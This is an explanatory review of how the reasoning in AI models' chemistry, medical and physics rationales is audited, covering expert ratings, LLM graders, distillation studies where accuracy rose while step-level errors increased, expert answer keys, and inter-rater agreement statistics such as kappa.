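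Chemists had already reviewed the reasoning of one of these models, ether0, in a very different way. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) trained ether0 on 640,730 chemistry problems and described it in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*. They recruited three experts with doctorates in organic chemistry, one with a doctorate in chemical engineering, and one doctoral candidate in organic chemistry. They gave each of the five 15 rationales to review and paid $10 per review. Narayanan and colleagues don't say how long a review took or whether the experts all rated the same 15.

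The experts used a five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", for three statements about each rationale:

- **Genuineness:** it contains no contrived or performative reasoning.
- **Faithfulness:** the model reached its answer from the rationale alone, without sudden leaps.
- **Exploration:** it shows non-linear reasoning, self-reflection or backtracking.

None of these criteria covers whether the chemistry is true. Narayanan and colleagues conclude from the ratings that the reasoning is "generally coherent" and proceeds logically from question to answer. But a rationale could score well on all three criteria if it reasoned sensibly from an amide that the molecule doesn't contain. The ratings are therefore compatible with the later finding by Li and colleagues that every model they tested, including ether0, fabricated functional groups in its rationales.

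One of ether0's published rationales shows how much the two kinds of review can disagree. The task was to work out the structure of a plant compound, azaleatin. The model apparently had not learned the name, so it made up the label "Quercetin-C" for quercetin, a related compound, with an extra methyl group. It then reached the right structure, which OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, among others, had failed to do. A reviewer searching the literature for "Quercetin-C" might mark it as an invented substance, but one rating exploration would probably be impressed, with good reason, because the label was useful and described the molecule correctly.

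The second statement also concerns faithfulness, which the experts could not judge by reading. Li and colleagues did not report editing tests for ether0, but they estimated how sensitive its answers were to each word of the rationale. Words for functional groups had about 0.6 times the average influence, and pieces of SMILES had 1.6 times. This is weaker evidence than an editing test would give, but it suggests that ether0's answers, like Chem-R's, depended less on the prose than a reader would assume.

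Still, when Narayanan and colleagues trained a second version of the model on the same problems without the reasoning, it did worse on most tasks. As training of the original model went on, its answers improved, but its rationales began to contain made-up chemicals and stray words in other alphabets. The team had to filter out the worst rationales before the final phase.

Chemists can also rate factual correctness directly. For *MolReasoner*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) had experts score some of the responses from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual correctness, and had a language model grade the rest.

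## A medical model whose answers improved while its reasoning got worse

*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines how distillation affects a model's rationales. This study, too, split the work between a language model, which graded about 36,000 steps of medical reasoning, and a clinical expert, who checked 150.

In distillation, a strong model (the teacher) writes solutions to many questions, and developers train a weaker model (the student) to reproduce them. The student costs much less to run than the teacher, and a hospital can run it on its own computers. Phillips and colleagues trained SynthPert this way, on explanations by o4-mini. The training makes the student more likely to produce the teacher's wording, one short piece of text at a time, but does not check whether what the student later writes is true. Developers usually test the student by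 counting its correct answers.

### Ten points on the vote, three on a single answer

The teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2, and the student was Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025 with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained the student on the teacher's solutions to practice questions for the US medical licensing examination, then compared it with the original Qwen3-8B on 1,273 other questions. Each version answered every question 64 times, and the researchers scored its most common answer. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 84.4% with training. The student's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely, with the average mismatch (the expected calibration error) falling from 0.096 to 0.034.

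To check the reasoning, Jiang and colleagues split the first of the 64 rationales for each question into steps, at numbered items if it had any and otherwise at paragraphs. The automated grader was Kimi-K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was given the question, the official answer and a single step, and labelled the step correct, wrong or uncertain.

| Model | Correct steps | Wrong steps | Uncertain steps | Error rate |
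|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original student | 7,081 | 3,117 | 997 | 30.6% |
| Distilled student | 4,058 | 4,113 | 791 | 50.3% |
| Teacher | 5,700 | 1,194 | 301 | 17.3% |

The error rate leaves out uncertain steps, but the gap between the two students stays at about 18 points whether those steps count as correct or wrong. The distilled student wrote shorter rationales, averaging 7.0 steps instead of 8.8, but they contained more wrong steps (3.2 on average, up from 2.4) and fewer correct ones (3.2, down from 5.6).

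The 84.4% is the accuracy of a vote among 64 rationales, but the grader read only one of them. That one rationale's accuracy follows from other counts in the study. Both students were right on 784 questions, both were wrong on 207, and the distilled student was right on 943, so the original student must have been right on 907. Accuracy on the rationales the grader read therefore rose only from 71% to 74%.

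A small change in the rationales can change the result of a vote. Suppose 28 of 64 rationales end with the right answer and 32 end with the same wrong one. If training moves three of those 32 to the right answer, the vote becomes correct, although the share of rationales with the right answer has risen by less than five percentage points. Much of the improvement came from questions where the right answer had been the runner-up in the original student's vote. There were 196 of these, and distillation made the right answer the winner on 123.

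### A clinical expert's check of 150 steps

The clinical expert reviewed 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. The estimated error rates were 27.4% for the original student, 40.7% for the distilled student and 2.4% for the teacher. The grader's error rates ranked the three models in the same order. Most of the steps the expert marked wrong contained substantive medical falsehoods.

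These percentages are weighted estimates. The researchers stratified the sample, dividing the steps into groups and sampling each group separately. They do not describe the groups, but they reweighted the results to match the grader's overall distribution of labels, which suggests that they grouped steps by label. This ensures that the expert sees enough steps of each kind, but the sample no longer has the same mix as the full set.

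An invented example shows how reweighting corrects for this. Say the expert reviewed 50 of the original student's steps, half of which the grader had marked wrong. If 20 of those 25 were false, along with 1 of the 25 that the grader had passed, the raw error rate would be 42%. That is too high, because steps marked wrong make up half of the sample but only 30.6% of the steps the grader decided. Giving each half its proper weight yields

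0.306 × 20/25 + 0.694 × 1/25 ≈ 27%

Jiang and colleagues don't report how many steps came from each model. If there were 50 from each and the sample were a simple random one, the gap of 13.3 points between the two students would have a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.274 × 0.726/50 + 0.407 × 0.593/50) ≈ 0.18

The confidence interval would run from about −5 to 32 points. If distillation had made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still appear about 8% of the time. Stratifying by label can narrow the margin if the expert mostly agrees with the grader and widen it if not, but the researchers don't report how often the two agree. The expert's estimates therefore support the grader's ordering of the two students, but would not establish the gap without the grader's much larger sample. The evidence that the teacher is more accurate is stronger, because its rate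 was 25 points below the original student's, with a margin of about 13 points on the same assumptions.

The expert and the grader disagreed most about the teacher. The grader marked 17.3% of the teacher's steps wrong, compared with the expert's 2.4%. By the expert's judgment, at most about one in seven of the grader's error labels for the teacher could be right, compared with up to four in five for the distilled student. These proportions are rough because the 2.4% may rest on only one or two false steps, but they suggest that the grader's error rates are too high, by a factor that varies between models.

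### Fewer errors behind right answers, more errors overall

Each student's rationales were more accurate when its answers were right. The table gives the grader's error rates for questions that both students answered correctly or both answered incorrectly.

| Student | Both right (784 questions) | Both wrong (207 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.1% | 49.4% |
| Distilled | 37.5% | 74.8% |

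So for both students, a right answer was a sign of a better rationale, whereas in Chem-R's chemistry it was almost no guide to whether the rationale contained a fabricated group. Yet the student with more right answers had the higher overall rate of reasoning errors.

These findings are compatible because an overall error rate depends on the rates behind right and wrong answers as well as on how many answers are right. If all rationales had the same number of steps, it would be

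overall rate = *a* × (rate behind right answers) + (1 − *a*) × (rate behind wrong answers)

where *a* is the share of right answers. Suppose distillation had only raised *a* from 0.71 to 0.74 and left the original student's two rates alone. The overall error rate would have dropped by 0.03 × (49.4 − 22.1), or about 0.8 points. But distillation also raised the rate behind right answers by 15 points and the rate behind wrong answers by 25, which far outweighs that small drop. With the table's figures, the formula gives about 30% for the original student and 47% for the distilled one. The measured values are 30.6% and 50.3%. They differ somewhat because rationales vary in length and because the table omits the 282 questions that only one student got right.

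If the distilled student answered every question correctly, and its rationales were as error-prone as those now behind its right answers, its rationale error rate would be 37.5%. That is still above the original student's 30.6% for right and wrong answers together. The two models' overall rates don't show that right answers come with worse reasoning. Drawing that conclusion would be an ecological fallacy, an inference from the averages of groups to the individuals in them. The reverse inference also fails, because a more accurate model doesn't necessarily write better rationales, even if right answers have better rationales within one model.

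Developers who reuse a model's rationales to train another model often keep only those that reach the right answer, because checking every step is expensive. This filter would remove many of the distilled student's worst rationales, but those it kept would still contain more errors than the original student's unfiltered output.

The gap between each student's error rates on right and wrong answers is probably somewhat exaggerated. As in the SynthPert audit, a concluding step could count as wrong just for naming the wrong answer. One such step per rationale could account for about 11 points of the original student's 27-point gap and about 14 of the distilled student's 37. Harder questions may also produce both more wrong answers and more false steps. Neither problem explains why the distilled student had a higher error rate on the 784 questions that both students got right. Jiang and colleagues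 compared the two rationales for each of these questions and found that the distilled student's error rate was 12.1 points higher on average (95% confidence interval 10.2 to 14.1).

### Other graders and other ways of splitting the text

The researchers also had two smaller language models, GLM-4-32B and Hunyuan-A13B, grade the steps for the first 500 questions. GLM-4-32B graded them twice, once with an instruction to ignore tone and confident phrasing and once without.

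| Grader | Original student | Distilled student | Steps left uncertain (original, distilled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 (all questions) | 30.6% | 50.3% | 9%, 9% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 18.2% | 26.0% | 67%, 76% |
| GLM-4-32B, told to ignore tone | 9.7% | 17.3% | 61%, 69% |
| GLM-4-32B, not told | 11.6% | 26.0% | 52%, 56% |

Every grader found more errors after distillation, but the error rates they reported differed so much that rates from different graders are not comparable, even for the same texts. If one study had graded the original student with Kimi-K2.6 and another had graded the distilled student with GLM-4-32B, distillation would have appeared to cut the error rate from 30.6% to 17.3%.

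The smaller graders add less support than the table suggests, because they left most steps uncertain. If all those steps count as correct, the gap shrinks to 1.6 points for GLM-4-32B with the instruction about tone and to 0.25 points for Hunyuan-A13B. Cohen's kappa between these two graders was only 0.434 on the steps both judged. On steps where they gave the same verdict, the distilled student's error rate was still 9.8 points higher.

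Graders also differ on easier tasks. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models compare 600 answers to difficult exam questions with the official answers. The models' verdicts were 96.5% accurate on average, but their leniency, the share of a grader's mistakes that involved accepting a wrong answer, differed by up to 56.1 percentage points between models. When only 3.5% of verdicts are mistaken, leniency can't shift measured accuracy by more than a few points. Graders of medical steps disagree much more often, so differences in leniency can matter much more.

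The way the researchers split the text mattered as much as the choice of grader. They tried two other splitting rules on the first 500 questions, with Kimi-K2.6 as the grader.

| Splitting rule | Original student | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered items or paragraphs (all questions) | 30.6% | 50.3% |
| Groups of sentences | 60.1% | 77.5% |
| A fixed number of words | 59.1% | 77.3% |

The original student's error rate nearly doubled although its rationales had not changed. The sentence rule split each rationale into about 5 pieces instead of 9, and longer pieces fail more often, as with the gene essays. If errors were independent, the longer pieces alone would raise the rate from 31% to about 47%. The rest of the increase may come from text that the first rule had dropped, such as anything after the twelfth step, or from a grader being stricter with longer passages.

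Splitting has the same effect when researchers break text into single claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) split the same set of machine-written biographies by several methods and got different numbers of claims and different scores for factual precision. It recommends discarding any claim the original text does not support, since splitting can introduce statements the model never made.

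### Controls for style and for the official answer

The original student often wrote in numbered outlines, while the distilled student wrote smoother prose. A grader might score one style lower. GLM-4-32B evidently did, since its gap between the two students fell from 14.3 points to 7.7 with the instruction to ignore tone.

Jiang and colleagues therefore had Kimi-K2.6 rewrite the original student's steps as fluent prose and the distilled student's steps as outlines. After the swap, the error rates were 26.1% for the original student and 47.7% for the distilled one, so style does not explain the gap that Kimi-K2.6 found. Kimi-K2.6 also checked that the rewrites kept the original meaning and graded them, so the test was less independent than it would have been with a different rewriter.

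In another control, the grader did not see the official answer and was told not to penalise a step just for considering another diagnosis. The distilled student still had a higher error rate (46.2%) than the original student (28.8%), but the gap shrank for steps that proposed or weighed a diagnosis. With the official answer in view, the grader had marked 31.1% of the original student's steps of this kind as wrong, and 61.8% of the distilled student's. In the control, the figures were 33.2% and 43.3%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The apparent collapse in differential diagnosis may largely reflect the grader penalising reasonable hypotheses that differed from the official answer.

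The wording would give readers little warning of the change. In both students, steps with cautious words such as "may" or "likely" were about 24 percentage points more likely to be wrong than other steps. But the distilled student used such words about as often as the original, even though many more of its steps were wrong.

### Where the pattern holds and where it stops

The researchers repeated the experiment with four other students on the first 500 questions. The accuracy figures here come from one rationale per question.

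| Student | Right answers, before → after | Step error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 48.6% → 67.6% | 56.5% → 49.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% → 73.6% | 31.2% → 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6% → 76.6% | 31.0% → 50.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% → 80.8% | 31.5% → 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% → 84.2% | 22.8% → 30.6% |

Before distillation, the least accurate model had the highest rate of reasoning errors, the most accurate had the lowest, and the other three were about the same. Greater accuracy therefore does not generally come with worse reasoning. But after distillation, four of these student models gave more accurate answers with worse reasoning.

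Unlike the other students, Mistral-7B, the weakest at the start, improved in both its answers and its steps. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it lacked basic competence and that the teacher's solutions supplied it. However, the grader marked 14.9% of its steps as uncertain after distillation, up from 0.1% before. If all the uncertain steps were wrong, its error rate would be about 57% both before and after, so its reasoning may not have improved at all.

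Distillation also raised Qwen3-8B's step error rate on two other sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, the error rate rose from 32.2% to 49.5%, while accuracy barely changed (59.6% before, 59.4% after). On MedBullets5, a set of harder clinical cases, the error rate rose from 65.5% to 78.4%, while accuracy improved from 53.4% to 57.4%.

Outside medicine, the pattern was weaker or absent. The researchers trained a separate student on the teacher's solutions to GSM8K math problems. Its accuracy hardly changed (92.4% to 92.6%), but its step error rate rose from 6.7% to 11.3%. The student may have learned to make errors from the teacher's solutions, because the teacher's step error rate (8.8%) was higher than the student's before training. In the medical test, the teacher's error rate was far lower than the student's, both before and after training.

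On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.6%. The step error rate fell from 9.2% to 8.6% when all steps were pooled but rose by 1.1 points when averaged by question, so the change in error rate is too small to count as evidence either way.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the risk arises when a short answer leaves most of the rationale unchecked and the student can imitate an expert's style without the expert's knowledge. This fits their results, but they reached this conclusion partly by explaining the exceptions. School science questions differ from the medical ones in both difficulty and how closely the reasoning is tied to the answer, so these comparisons can't show which difference matters.

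### Possible causes and a possible remedy

A student model trained on a teacher model's output learns the teacher's style more easily than its knowledge. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's output picked up its fluent, confident manner but were less factual than ChatGPT. This could explain why a student is less accurate than its teacher, but not why it writes more false steps than it did before training on the teacher's output.

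Forgetting might explain the errors in the medical model's reasoning. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a mix of known and new facts. As a model learned the new facts, its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 percentage points. Accuracy stayed stable when the training contained only known facts. Penalising the model for drifting from its earlier predictions reduced the drop to about 2 points. A teacher's medical solutions probably include many facts that an 8-billion-parameter student does not know, but Jiang and colleagues did not test whether forgetting caused the errors. Training the medical student with the same penalty would show how much of the decline in its reasoning comes from forgetting.

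Other experiments have deliberately separated the correctness of answers from the correctness of reasoning. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained small models on right answers paired with either correct or deliberately wrong reasoning. On questions about which events overlapped in time, Qwen3-1.7B got 63.9% right after training on wrong reasoning and 52.9% after training on correct reasoning. On web search questions, training on correct reasoning worked better (26.3% compared with 20.3%). A model can therefore learn to answer well from right answers even when the reasoning that accompanies them is false.

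False steps may also not contribute to the answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used language models to map how each step in 1,260 rationales depended on earlier ones. In the reasoning models it studied, such as DeepSeek-R1, the final answer did not depend on most of the wrong steps. These models write long rationales and often correct themselves, so the result may not apply to a student model that writes seven steps.

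Jiang and colleagues ruled out one simple explanation, that the distilled student picks an answer first and then generates a rationale to support it. They measured the probability of each option before the student had written any reasoning. The option it eventually chose averaged 0.64, down from 0.75 in the original student, so the distilled student's answer was less fixed at the start and settled later in the rationale.

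A remedy might be to correct the student's own reasoning during training instead of only showing it the teacher's. In *CausalOPD* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026), a student wrote its own rationale, and a teacher with access to expert rules found the first step that broke one of them. The student was then trained to continue from just before that step. Across clinical, legal and industrial tasks, right answers with wrong reasoning made up 4.4% of the results, compared with 15.7% for a method that trained on whole rationales. However, the teacher would miss a false medical claim that contradicted none of its rules.

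## Marking rationales against reasoning written by experts

When Kimi-K2.6 graded the steps of the distilled medical model, it had the official answer but no account of how a physician would reach it. Experts can instead write out the reasoning for each question once, and an automated grader can then compare any number of models' rationales with it.

*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents MedThink-Bench, a key of expert-written reasoning for 500 medical questions.

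### From expert steps to a score

The questions come from ten public collections, including licensing examinations. Medical experts selected those that take several steps of reasoning, in ten fields from pathology and pharmacology to public health and ethics. Two physicians independently annotated each question with the steps that lead to its answer, and a third settled any disagreements.

Twelve models then answered the questions and explained their reasoning. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded each rationale against one expert step at a time. It received the question, the whole rationale and the step, and decided whether the rationale supported that step. The score is the share of expert steps the rationale supports, so a rationale that supports four of five steps, in any order, scores 0.8.

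Zhou and colleagues compared the grader's scores with those that ten medical professionals gave the rationales. They also ran the grader again without the expert steps, so it had to infer which steps a question needed.

| | Grader with expert steps | Grader without them |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the professionals' scores | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.01 to 0.27 |
| Pairs of models ranked in the same order as by the professionals | 62 of 66 | 35 of 66 |
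| Lowest and highest model score | 0.48 and 0.77 | 0.82 and 0.91 |

Without the key, the grader gave every model a high score, whereas the professionals' scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. It also ranked the models barely better than chance. The pair counts are derived from the reported rank correlations (0.88 and 0.06).

The key also made the choice of grader matter less. The larger models that Zhou and colleagues tried as graders gave Llama-3.3-70B's rationales scores between 0.52 and 0.55. Three small Llama models gave them much higher scores, between 0.70 and 0.89.

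It is less clear what the professionals were agreeing with. Zhou and colleagues write in one place that the professionals checked for each annotated step, and in another that the professionals judged for themselves how many steps a question needed. If the professionals used the same list as the grader, their agreement shows that GPT-4o-mini can find listed points in a text, but not that the list was good.

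### What an F1 of 0.843 means

Zhou and colleagues also compared the grader's individual verdicts with the professionals'. Averaged over the twelve models, the professionals agreed with 84.9% of the credit the grader gave (precision), and the grader credited 83.9% of what the professionals had credited (recall). F1, which combines the two, was 0.843.

Suppose there are 100 expert steps and the professionals credit 60 of them. Those averages would then give roughly this result:

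| | Professionals credit the step | Professionals do not |
|---|---|---|
| Grader credits the step | 50 | 9 |
| Grader does not | 10 | 31 |

The two disagree on 19 steps, but their totals are 59 and 60 because the mistakes cancel out. This would explain why the models' overall scores are so close (0.769 and 0.759 for MedGemma-27B, for example). The grader is therefore better at comparing models over hundreds of questions than at detecting whether one rationale contains a particular step.

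F1 can also make a grader look better than it is. In this example, a program that credited every step would have an F1 of 0.75. The grader's Cohen's kappa is about 0.61.

### Credit for an idea the model gave up

In one published error, the grader credited a line of reasoning that Qwen3-32B had considered but later rejected, and so scored the rationale higher than the experts did.

For example, a patient might be anaemic, and one of the four steps in the expert's reasoning might be that her low haptoglobin, a blood protein, points to the destruction of red cells. The model writes that low haptoglobin could mean this, then decides that liver disease explains the low level better and drops the idea. The grader looks for support anywhere in the text and gives credit for the initial suggestion. If the rationale supports one other step, it scores 50% instead of 25%.

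The grader could instead judge whether the rationale still supports the step at the end. This matters most for models that try out several ideas before they answer. Ideas that a model later drops cannot be the only source of undeserved credit, though, because precision was lowest (0.800) for Llama-3.3-70B, which is not trained to reason that way.

Zhou and colleagues also describe the opposite error, in which the grader marked key information as missing but experts found the essential points in the text.

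### Full marks with a false claim

Marking a rationale against an expert's written reasoning measures coverage, the share of expected points that appear in the rationale, but not how many of the rationale's own claims are true.

For the question about giving O-negative red cells to an AB-positive patient, a haematologist's key might have three steps: type O cells lack the A and B antigens, Rh-negative cells lack RhD, and so the patient's antibodies against these antigens, if any, have nothing to bind to. The rationale with the false claim that AB patients have antibodies against A and B covers all three steps and gets full marks. A model that wrote only "O-negative donors can give red cells to almost anyone" would make no false claim but score zero. The program that scores *PertReason*'s mechanisms also ignores extra false links.

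Coverage also favours models that write more. OpenAI's o3 answered the most questions correctly on MedThink-Bench (69.2%), but MedGemma-27B, which answered only 38.4% correctly, had the highest reasoning score. Some of the steps the reviewers found missing from o3's responses may have been in its hidden reasoning.

Within the same model, rationales that reached the right answer tended to cover the expert steps better. The correlation between the professionals' scores and correctness averaged 0.436. The scoring method probably produces part of this correlation, because the last expert steps lead to the official answer and a rationale that reaches a different answer is unlikely to support them.

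### Right verdicts by other routes

The second problem with a key is that there may be several good ways to reach an answer. In *Beyond Verdicts* (August 2026), Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou measured how often models take a different route from an expert and whether that route is sound. They used 84 false health claims, each citing a real study and misrepresenting it. Experts writing for the site Health Feedback had already explained what was wrong with each claim.

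GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B read the claim and the full study, then gave a verdict and justified it in a few sentences. If a model correctly judged the claim "incorrect", GPT-5 split the model's justification into separate arguments, and did the same with the expert's explanation. Each argument contained what the study did, what it found, why the claim does not follow, and the type of fallacy. A model's argument matched the expert's if it named the same fallacy and three language models rated its content as similar enough.

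To pass a further check, the arguments that did not match had to agree with the cited study, address the claim, and be enough to justify the verdict. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Right verdicts | Claims where the reasoning matched the expert's | Matching arguments | Other arguments judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | 32.1% | 30 of 158 | 99 of 128 (77%) |
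| Qwen3-32B | 73.4% | 15.5% | 13 of 127 | 89 of 114 (78%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.6% | 8.3% | 10 of 84 | 63 of 74 (85%) |

Verdict accuracy overstated how often the models reasoned well by 36 to 58 percentage points, if only the expert's reasoning counts as good. But 79% of the arguments that differed from the expert's were valid. Including these, 304 of the 369 arguments behind correct verdicts (82%) were valid. A grader that accepted only the expert's reasoning would have rejected 251 of these 304.

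In one case about hydroxychloroquine, the expert objected only that the claim generalised too hastily. The model's rationale included the same objection and a second one, that the claim left out relevant evidence. The second objection was not in the answer key, but it passed every check.

Of the 65 arguments that failed, 26 contained a claim the cited study did not support. Most of the others described the study accurately but were too weak to justify the verdict, so an expert who only checked facts would have passed them.

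The 82% may be too high. One author did the manual checking, knew which model had written each argument, and rechecked only the parts that had failed the first time, so the recheck could only raise the pass rate. For Qwen3-32B, the recheck raised the share of arguments that differed from the expert's but agreed with the study from 49.6% to 81.1%. Without it, at most 60% of that model's arguments could have been accepted, instead of 80%. The three language models being tested were also the judges of relevance and sufficiency.

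The verdicts themselves are weak evidence that a model understood the study. All 84 claims were false, so a model that always answered "incorrect" would score 100%. When Ghafoor and colleagues withheld the study altogether, the three models gave the right verdict 77% to 85% of the time, more often than with the full text.

### Physics answers and derivations

Graders can reject valid alternatives even when they look only at the final answer. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions from six benchmarks that models had apparently failed. On one question, GPT-5.6-Sol gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6), while the answer key had √6*P*/18. The grading program gave no credit, although the two expressions are equal. On the three benchmarks built from public sources, the physicists attributed 148 of 152 apparent failures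 to the grader, the question or the answer key, and four to the model.

These physicists judged final answers and did not mark the derivations step by step. Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* that step-by-step marking would take much longer, because experts often have to work through a problem themselves before they can spot an error.

Automated graders have trouble with derivations too. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) found that models recognised fully correct handwritten solutions fairly reliably, but were less certain and slightly generous with partial credit. They were also less consistent when a student's reasoning did not follow the standard approach.

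Written derivations are also imperfect answer keys. For *Physics* (2025), a set of university-level problems, trained annotators wrote full solutions. A later audit corrected 245 of the reference answers. In 264 other problems it corrected only the worked solution, so people too can give right answers with faulty working.

### Finding the error an expert marked

Experts can also mark the errors in a solution instead of writing out the correct steps. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) collected solutions in which experts had marked the errors. They then tested whether models could find those errors. A model first had to classify a solution as correct or flawed. A Claude model then judged whether the error identified by the tested model was the one the expert had marked.

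One of the collections has 191 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with a correct and a flawed solution. GPT-4 drafted the flawed solutions, and experts rewrote most of them to make the errors harder to spot.

| Model (early 2025 or before) | Flawed solutions it called flawed | Flawed solutions where it named the expert's error | Correct solutions it called flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
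| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92% | 65% | 42% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 62% | 45% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 41% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 31% | 46% |

o3-mini rejected about 183 of the flawed solutions but named the expert's error in only 118, so it rejected at least 65 without identifying that error. A model can do this by solving the problem itself and noticing that the final answers differ. It also rejected almost half of the correct solutions, so its 96% owes something to a general readiness to find fault.

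Some of these mismatches come from disagreement about where a solution first goes wrong. Even when a model was given the correct and flawed solutions side by side, with labels, it picked the same first error as the expert only 74% of the time.

Models did much better when they had to judge every sentence separately. In a collection of arguments about surgical cases, o3-mini flagged 85% of the sentences that both medical reviewers had called flawed, and gave the reviewers' reason for 82%. These sentences were easier to judge because Recchia and colleagues left out those on which the reviewers disagreed. Still, the small gap between the two figures suggests that judging one sentence at a time helps a grader find the actual error.

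Errors were hardest to find in arguments that reached the right conclusion. In a programming test, models read arguments about whether a piece of code worked. o3-mini's explanation of the problem matched the annotator's 60% of the time when the set included arguments with wrong conclusions, but 24% of the time on arguments that reached the right conclusion by faulty reasoning. In most of the latter cases, only one of the two human annotators had noticed a flaw, so the annotations were doubtful. But if the same holds in science, automated graders will be least reliable on rationales for right answers, where readers have the least reason to look for mistakes.

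### Two right answers side by side

Physicians can also compare two rationales directly, without a key. In *MedGuideX*, Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026) had physicians compare rationales from GPT-5 with those from a model also called MedGuideX, which has 9 billion parameters and learned from decision rules in US clinical guidelines. They chose 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly, so any difference had to lie in the reasoning.

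Two practising physicians each judged 20 cases, 10 of which both judged, for a total of 40 comparisons. They saw each case, its official diagnosis and both rationales in random order, without the models' names.

| Quality | MedGuideX better | GPT-5 better | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the case evidence | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Validity of the reasoning | 23 | 6 | 11 |
| Completeness | 36 | 3 | 1 |
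| Clarity | 17 | 16 | 7 |

The physicians usually preferred one rationale's reasoning over the other's, so a correct diagnosis did not determine how good the reasoning was. Shen, Cao and colleagues report that MedGuideX won 85% of the comparisons on case evidence, excluding ties. Counting ties, it won 17 of 40, and the physicians saw no difference in half. These preferences also do not measure how many claims in either rationale were false.

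The clearest difference was in completeness, which may partly reflect length. In a published example from outside the comparison, MedGuideX wrote a long paragraph and GPT-5 a few sentences, and GPT-5's hidden reasoning was not available to judge. In a larger set of cases scored by a language model, MedGuideX also covered more of the steps clinicians had written (63%, compared with 51% for GPT-5). GPT-5 diagnosed more of those cases correctly (55%, compared with 41% for MedGuideX).

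The answers may not always have been equally correct. In the published sample of the questionnaire, the official diagnosis is hyperlipemic abdominal crisis, severe pain caused by very high blood fats without pancreatitis, but one of the two responses concludes that the patient has acute pancreatitis. Either the sample is only an illustration, or the language model that checked the diagnoses accepted a wrong one. A physician who could see the official diagnosis would probably have marked that response down.

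The longer example also has a right answer with an error in its rationale. A woman had fluid under the retina of one eye, and her doctors saw a few inflammatory cells in the vitreous, the gel that fills the eye, but no inflammation in the anterior chamber at the front. MedGuideX correctly diagnosed central serous chorioretinopathy, a build-up of fluid under the retina, but wrote that the cells were in the anterior chamber. GPT-5 located the cells correctly but got the diagnosis wrong.

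## How far reviewers agree and how often they err

Two reviewers can agree on a claim and both be wrong. Suppose a rationale recommends a drug that the national guideline dropped last year. Two physicians who learned the older guideline may both mark the recommendation correct, and their shared mistake will count as agreement. Agreement shows how consistently reviewers label claims. To measure their accuracy, auditors need claims whose truth they have established in some other way.

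Disagreement between reviewers puts a lower limit on their average error rate. If one reviewer calls a claim true and another calls it false, one of them must be wrong. If two reviewers disagree on 15% of claims, their error rates must therefore average at least 7.5%, and the average is higher if both are wrong about some of the same claims.

### How rare errors lower kappa

Auditors often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. In both examples below, two reviewers label 100 claims and agree on 90. Each reviewer marks 10 claims as wrong in one example and 50 in the other.

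| | Errors rare | Errors common |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark the claim wrong | 5 | 45 |
| Only one marks it wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Both mark it correct | 85 | 45 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Agreement on errors | 50% | 90% |
| Agreement on correct claims | 94% | 90% |

Agreement on errors is the share of one reviewer's "wrong" labels that the other reviewer also gave. When errors are rare, two reviewers can agree on 90% of all labels but have a kappa of only 0.44 because they agree on just half of the errors. The low kappa is reasonable, since the purpose of an audit is to find errors.

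Kappa also depends on the share of claims that are false. Suppose each reviewer catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 4% of true ones, and their mistakes are independent. If half the claims are false, the reviewers agree on 80% of claims and kappa is 0.59. If only 5% are false, the same reviewers agree on 91% and kappa drops to 0.38. Kappas from audits with different shares of false claims therefore don't show which audit had the better reviewers.

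In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 12,000 answers that models gave to simulated patients' questions about their scans. It gave a 1 for a clinically significant error, a 2 for an ambiguous or incomplete answer, and a 3 for an accurate and complete one. A panel of radiologists settled the final scores for a random sample of 1,200 answers. Gemini's scores matched the panel's on 90.5% of them, though this overall figure doesn't show whether agreement differed between good and bad answers.

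Shin and colleagues measured agreement between reviewers with Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa that assumes much less chance agreement when one label dominates. Their full published table of Gemini's scores against the panel's gives an AC1 of 0.90 and a kappa of 0.23. The counts are more informative than either measure. The panel found fault with 34 answers. Gemini flagged 22 of these and another 99 that the panel considered accurate and complete, so 82% of its flags were false alarms by the panel's standard.

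An audit should publish the full table of labels and report agreement separately for errors and for correct claims. Jin and colleagues' audit of GPT-4V gives kappas of 0.47 to 0.70, but without such a table, readers can't tell how often the two physicians found the same flaws.

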